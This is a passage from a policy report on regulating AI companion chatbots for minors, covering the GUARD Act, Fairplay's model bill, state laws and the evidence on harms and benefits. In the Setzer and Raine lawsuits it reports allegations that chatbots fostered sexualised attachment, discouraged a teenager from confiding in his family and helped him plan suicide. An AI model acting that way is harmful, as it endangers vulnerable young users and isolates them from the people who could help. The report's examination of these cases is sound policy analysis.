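About 84% of these participants used AI mostly for productivity. Without it, they asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to ChatGPT. This supports Golin's general worry about lost human contact but weakens his case for focusing on companions. A chatbot that doesn't pose as a friend may also reduce contact with friends, such as when a teenager asks ChatGPT about algebra instead of asking a classmate.

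No published trial appears to have assigned minors to use or give up an AI companion for weeks at a time, and no long-term study appears to have followed minors who use them. The available evidence is less direct. In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 20% of children who used AI, and 42% of daily users, said that a month without it would be hard, though some were surely thinking of homework. Of all the children surveyed, 56% said they would talk first to a trusted adult about their feelings, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot.

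*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyses Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers and describes attachment, emotional dependence and the use of bots in place of people. The posts show that some young people have these experiences, but people with a problem are the most likely to post about one. A review of the wider research, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, describes dependence and displacement as documented in some groups but not yet measured as effects across the population.

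### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Much of the public concern about companions comes from two deaths. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to bots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the product had drawn her son into an intense, sexualised attachment to a character, that he had withdrawn from the people around him, and that the company lacked adequate safeguards when he spoke of suicide. Character.AI expressed its condolences, announced new safety measures and argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot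 had contributed to Sewell's death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that he had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, that it became his closest confidant, and that it discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that Adam had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had bypassed its safeguards, breaching its terms, and that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times. No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI is liable.

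More cases followed in October 2026, when eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). In the same week, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Unlike surveys, the logs from a single case record what a chatbot told a child in danger. If its replies were harmful, the company's safeguards failed, however rare such conversations are. It is much harder to show that the child would otherwise have lived. Lawsuits also cannot show how common such deaths are, or how many teenagers a chatbot persuaded to seek help, because a prevented death does not lead to a lawsuit. The Raine case concerns a general-purpose chatbot that a boy had begun using for homework, so a rule that covered only products sold as companions would not have applied to it.

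### Teenagers with nobody else to talk to

The case for companions is strongest for isolated teenagers. The hopes AIBM lists are support at any hour without judgement, a place to practise social skills, and relief from loneliness. A bot can't displace friends a boy doesn't have, and he might otherwise spend the evening scrolling. Six in ten of Gallup's respondents said they often or always scrolled when lonely. In Robb and Mann's survey, 39% of users said they had practised a social skill with a companion and then used it in real life, most often starting a conversation.

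Maples and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 adult students who used Replika, and 3% said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Those roughly 30 people were describing their own past, and the study had no comparison group. But anyone who counts the Setzer and Raine cases as evidence of harm should also count these reports as evidence of benefit. If the reports are accurate, taking companions away from isolated teenagers could lead to some deaths even if it prevented others.

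The reply is that the same users are also the most exposed to harm. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, children who preferred the friendly chatbot reported more anxiety than those who preferred the plainer one, and their parents reported worse family relationships. In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 14% of children who were often lonely would take their feelings to a chatbot first, compared with 3% of those who were hardly ever or never lonely.

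Research on adults suggests that relief and dependence can also occur in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study that found a group of "satisfied dependents", users who were less lonely than others but scored higher on problematic use. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* reports that, in a large study of Japanese adults, the link between companion use and well-being was most positive among the loneliest. It also cites research linking heavy use to greater loneliness and dependence over time. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes how this might happen: people turn to a companion because they are lonely, feel better for a while, and grow more distant from the people they know.

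A chatbot might help without encouraging so much attachment. Kim and colleagues concluded that children found the plainer chatbot about as helpful as the friendly one but felt less close to it. The evidence for equal helpfulness is weak, because the friendly version scored 0.41 points higher on helpfulness, a wider gap than the one for trust, and the difference only fell short of statistical significance. A plainer chatbot would also have to appeal to the teenagers who need it, and in this experiment the more anxious children tended to prefer the friendly one, which promised always to be there.

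## Bans, design rules or parental controls

In May 2025, Golin asked lawmakers to ban companies from offering AI companions to children. That September, he said OpenAI should not aim ChatGPT at minors "until it is proven safe for them". He wants both restrictions set by law rather than left to voluntary promises.

The condition puts the burden of proof on the seller, as US law does for new drugs but not for most software. In his public statements, Golin has not specified what evidence would count as proof or who would judge it.

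### Four promises from companies

On 16 September 2025, the day of a Senate hearing on chatbots, OpenAI announced new parental controls and a version of ChatGPT for under-18s. In a statement published by Fairplay (2025), Golin called the announcement a cynical attempt to undermine the hearing. He said OpenAI had not offered to collect less data from teenagers or address ChatGPT's human-like features, and was leaving parents to manage the risks.

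OpenAI released the controls later that month. They let parents set hours when a teenager can't use ChatGPT, switch off its memory and keep conversations out of model training. The company therefore acted on data, but only for families who change the settings. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also said ChatGPT would not flirt with minors, which limits one human-like behaviour. In 2026 OpenAI added age prediction, which relies less on parents. According to Ambrose, the software estimates age from signals such as the times of day a person is active, and moves suspected minors to a filtered version. Adults wrongly identified as minors can correct the error with a selfie.

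Character.AI went further in October 2025, when it promised to stop offering minors open-ended chat. Golin called the plan "promising" but told Fairplay he wanted to know how the company would check ages and what it would offer teenagers instead. In November, the company closed open-ended chat to users it identified as minors and offered them interactive stories. Its bankruptcy revealed 2.1 million minors' accounts, but these don't prove the ban failed, since a teenager could keep an account without being able to chat.

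In April 2026 OpenAI published a child safety blueprint. Golin agreed with the company that AI is a new threat to children but called its response "half-measures". In Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), he said the blueprint failed to deal with unhealthy attachment, romantic role-play, suicide and violence. It is unclear what OpenAI has changed in ChatGPT because of it.

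A month later OpenAI endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, which Golin had supported for years. In Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI’s Endorsement of KOSA* (2026), he welcomed the momentum but pointed out that the endorsement did nothing to make OpenAI's own products safer. The House passed a package containing a version of the bill in June. A Senate committee later advanced rival proposals, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Neither version appears to have become law, so OpenAI has given up little by endorsing the bill.

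OpenAI and Character.AI delivered the main product changes they announced in 2025, so Golin's complaint is more persuasive about what they left out and about their ability to reverse voluntary changes at any time. Laws can also have gaps. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were trying to word state rules to exempt some of their key products.

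### What the GUARD Act would do

The GUARD Act is the federal bill closest to Golin's original demand. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on 28 October 2025. It would bar minors from AI companions even with their parents' consent. The Senate Judiciary Committee rewrote much of it, and both versions appear in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026).

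The original version covered any chatbot with human-like replies whose design encouraged or facilitated simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. In the amended version, a companion must simulate "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" with the user. It must also do at least one of the following:

- persistently express affection or attachment, or engage in interactions where the user makes emotional disclosures;
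- keep up a persona and present itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

On the day the law took effect, companies would have to freeze every companion account until its user proved they were an adult. A user could show government ID, or rely on a bank, phone or app-store account that had already checked it. Companies could also use any other "commercially reasonable" method, but a birth date typed by the user would not be enough. They would have to limit the data they collected for these checks and could not share it. The original bill required age checks for all chatbots, but the amended one requires them only for companions.

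The maximum civil penalty rose from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation. Companies would also face criminal fines of up to $250,000 if they knowingly or recklessly offered a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or pushes them towards suicide, self-harm or violence.

Senator Hawley's office announced in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the committee had approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. The bill has been on the Senate's calendar since 11 May, but the full Senate does not appear to have voted on it. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

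### Why Fairplay asked for design rules

Fairplay's response to the GUARD Act was more qualified than Golin's call for a ban five months earlier. In the *Statement on the GUARD Act* (2025), Fairplay and seven other groups welcomed the bill but argued that the most effective approach was to prohibit features that raise engagement at the expense of young people's safety. They also wanted a stronger definition of companions, to cover more of the chatbots causing harm, and age-verification language focused on keeping dangerous features away from minors. The statement does not name Golin, but he runs Fairplay.

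A ban and a strict design rule have much the same effect on an app that sells only a relationship, because little is left once the company removes the relational features. Golin praised Character.AI's withdrawal from the teenage market the day after the joint statement. The two policies differ much more for ChatGPT or Gemini. Teenagers could still use a plainer version of these chatbots under a design rule, but they would lose access entirely under a ban that treated the products as companions, as Golin treated Gemini.

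The groups' requests are also hard to combine within the GUARD Act. The more chatbots the definition covers, the more adults have to prove their age. The committee limited the age checks, but partly by narrowing the definition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, considers the new definition narrower but unclear in borderline cases. Golin does not appear to have issued a statement on the amended text.

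Fairplay's preferred alternative is a model bill that it wrote with the privacy group EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America. More than 70 organisations backed the bill at its launch in January 2026, according to EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026). In April, Golin urged OpenAI to stop obstructing state legislation of this kind. Fairplay reported that legislators in seven states had introduced versions by July. A federal version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), reached the House on 9 July.

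The June text of Winters, Williams and Bouffard's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) covers every system that simulates conversation, which avoids the problem of defining a companion. They write that the bill "does not outlaw chatbots". Companies would instead have to assess their products for the risk of death, suicide attempts, psychiatric emergencies, emotional dependence and compulsive use, and publish information about the results every quarter. For users under 18, they would have to disable any feature that creates an "unreasonable risk" of these harms. A state's attorney general would write the detailed rules.

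The bill requires a company to protect a minor if it knows the user's age or should know it from the circumstances, but does not require everyone to show ID. This standard would cover a child who mentions being in fifth grade, but could miss a teenager who gives few clues. Companies could not sell anyone's chat logs or use them to target advertising, and they could not train models on minors' conversations. Users could sue over privacy violations for at least $5,000 each.

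The bill would also make a company liable for any injury its chatbot caused, even if the company had taken all reasonable care. This would give companies a strong incentive to prevent harm, but they could still launch a chatbot without proving it safe, assess the risks themselves and pay damages later. Golin therefore supports a bill that would require less than he demanded of ChatGPT.

### State laws and the June 2026 bill

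Fairplay wants states to keep acting while Congress debates. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that California and New York passed the first laws on companion chatbots. California's law, SB 243, requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thinking, tell minors that they are talking to AI, remind them to take breaks and block sexually explicit material. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a separate bill that would have banned companion chatbots for minors.

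In 2026 California's legislature sent Newsom another bill, Adam's Law, which its sponsors call the country's most comprehensive protections for children using chatbots (California Senate, *A Victory for Children*). The text defines an independent audit of a company's child-safety systems. During the debate, an industry coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, complained that some duties applied to "users", a term the bill didn't define, and so might extend to adults. Fairplay's model bill deliberately protects adults as well as children.

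Golin worries that Congress will replace such laws with something weaker. In June 2026 he criticised a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, saying that it did nothing about suicide, sexual exploitation or unhealthy attachment, encouraged untested AI in schools and risked limiting what states could do (Fairplay, *Statement*, 2026). The draft does not appear to have come to a vote. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September Senate negotiators were working on a text that would override state AI laws while giving AI companies a duty of care. It is unclear whether that text developed from the June draft.

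A promise to exempt child-safety laws from a federal override might not satisfy Fairplay. When President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, Fairplay's *Statement* (2025) warned that an earlier proposal with such an exemption would still have overridden state limits on addictive algorithms and the use of children's data. The GUARD Act leaves in place any state law that protects users at least as well as it does.

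### Free speech, privacy and parental choice

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that published Ambrose's report, opposes the GUARD Act. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* argues that the ban restricts a wide range of speech based on its content and would probably fail in court. To defend a law that restricts speech based on its content, the government generally has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state had shown only a correlation between the games and aggression. If courts treat companions the same way, the government would have to prove harm, which is the opposite of what Golin wants.

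Whether such laws would survive a First Amendment challenge is uncertain. The judge in the Setzer case was not ready in May 2025 to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Fairplay and its co-authors say they wrote their model bill to survive constitutional challenges, and they classify chatbots as products. EPIC, testifying on a Maryland chatbot bill, asked for amendments to make it less likely to fall to a First Amendment challenge.

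Age checks also burden adults. EFF points out that millions of Americans lack current government ID or an account at a major bank, and that others may give up a service rather than link their identity to it. The Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* objects to identity checks for every chatbot user, but that criticism fits the original bill better than the amended one. Ambrose would instead let parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up, so that apps receive that signal without collecting ID. This protects privacy well but does nothing for a child whose parents never turn it on. Fairplay answers the privacy objection with the narrower age-verification language it requested in October 2025.

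ITIF also wants parents to decide, because a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old have different needs, as do two 16-year-olds, and the GUARD Act treats them all alike. It argues that companions can tutor and coach teenagers, or let them practise social skills under less pressure. According to Ambrose, Meta already requires a parent's approval before teenagers can use its AI characters. Golin said in his statement on ChatGPT that companies should make the platform safe instead of relying on parents to manage it. He does not appear to have directly answered ITIF's argument about lost benefits.

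Critics also object to parental controls on other grounds. Ambrose warns that the CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill built around parental oversight, would require companies to collect logs of children's conversations. That could expose a teenager who had asked about sexuality or a problem at home. Mullin makes EFF's case against the same bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026). Bernstein's policy brief for the Brookings Institution, *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), adds that children routinely get around parental controls and that companies have little reason to enforce them.

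### Plainer chatbots and approval before sale

In The Fulcrum's *AI Chatbots for Kids Should Act Like Tools, Not Friends*, Allie Maloney of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a default chatbot setting for under-18s without expressed emotions, small talk or other signs of a personality. She argues that a ban on companions would miss general-purpose chatbots with the same features, while her rule would keep them available for schoolwork. Golin does not appear to have responded publicly to her proposal, but it addresses the human-like features he accused OpenAI of ignoring. Its effect would depend largely on whether teenagers could change the default.

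Bernstein's proposal is closer to "proven safe". Before launching a companion, a company would have to show that the product stays within its guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. Bernstein compares this to the approval of drugs and medical devices. For companions already on sale, she thinks proposed bans for minors work like recalls, which remove a product until its maker has fixed it.

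She argues that competition makes this necessary, because a company that makes its bot less absorbing may lose users to competitors that don't. A common safety standard would remove that disadvantage. But to show that its product doesn't displace friendships, a company would have to study young people over a long period as they use it. The trial would need safeguards and parents' consent, and small firms might not be able to afford it.

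The GUARD Act also differs from a recall in that it gives no agency the power to readmit a companion that has passed a safety test. A company could return to the teenage market only by changing its chatbot until it no longer met the act's definition of a companion. This approach fits Golin's statement that companions are "unfit for kids" better than it fits his conditional demand about ChatGPT. He does not appear to have commented on Bernstein's plan.

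### A 15-year-old asks about a breakup

A 15-year-old who uses a general-purpose chatbot for chemistry homework might tell it one evening that her boyfriend has left her and ask whether she should text him. The chatbot might say it is sorry, ask how she feels and suggest waiting until morning.

| Approach | Chemistry homework | The breakup |
|---|---|---|
| Golin's standard for ChatGPT | Not offered to her until proven safe | Not offered to her until proven safe |
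| GUARD Act, as amended | Allowed if the chatbot is not a companion | Unclear |
| People-First model bill | Allowed, possibly with a parent's consent | Allowed, with risky features disabled |
| Parental controls | Her parents decide | Her parents decide |
| Plainer default | Allowed | Allowed, in an impersonal style |
| Approval before sale | Allowed if the product has no companion features | Companion features need approval first |

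The uncertainty about the GUARD Act comes from the word "sustained". The girl has made an emotional disclosure, and the chatbot has responded. If "sustained" applies only to "interpersonal relationship", one sympathetic exchange might be enough to make the chatbot a companion. If it also applies to "emotional interaction", a single evening probably would not be enough. A company facing a $250,000 penalty may not want to risk the broader reading. It could train the chatbot to change the subject with minors, or shut them out altogether, which EFF predicts many companies would do. If the company shut minors out, the girl would lose the chemistry help too.

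The model bill leaves each state to decide whether a company needs a parent's consent to process the chat logs of users under 13 or under 18. The girl could talk about the breakup without asking her parents if her state chose 13, but she would need permission to use the chatbot at all if it chose 18.

One conversation would not make her emotionally dependent under the model bill, which reserves that term for people who rely on a chatbot as a primary source of support or social connection. But if the chatbot then messaged her every morning for a week to ask how she slept, the company would have to consider whether these unprompted messages created an unreasonable risk of dependence. If they did, it would have to switch them off for her, though she could still ask the chatbot about chemistry or the boy.
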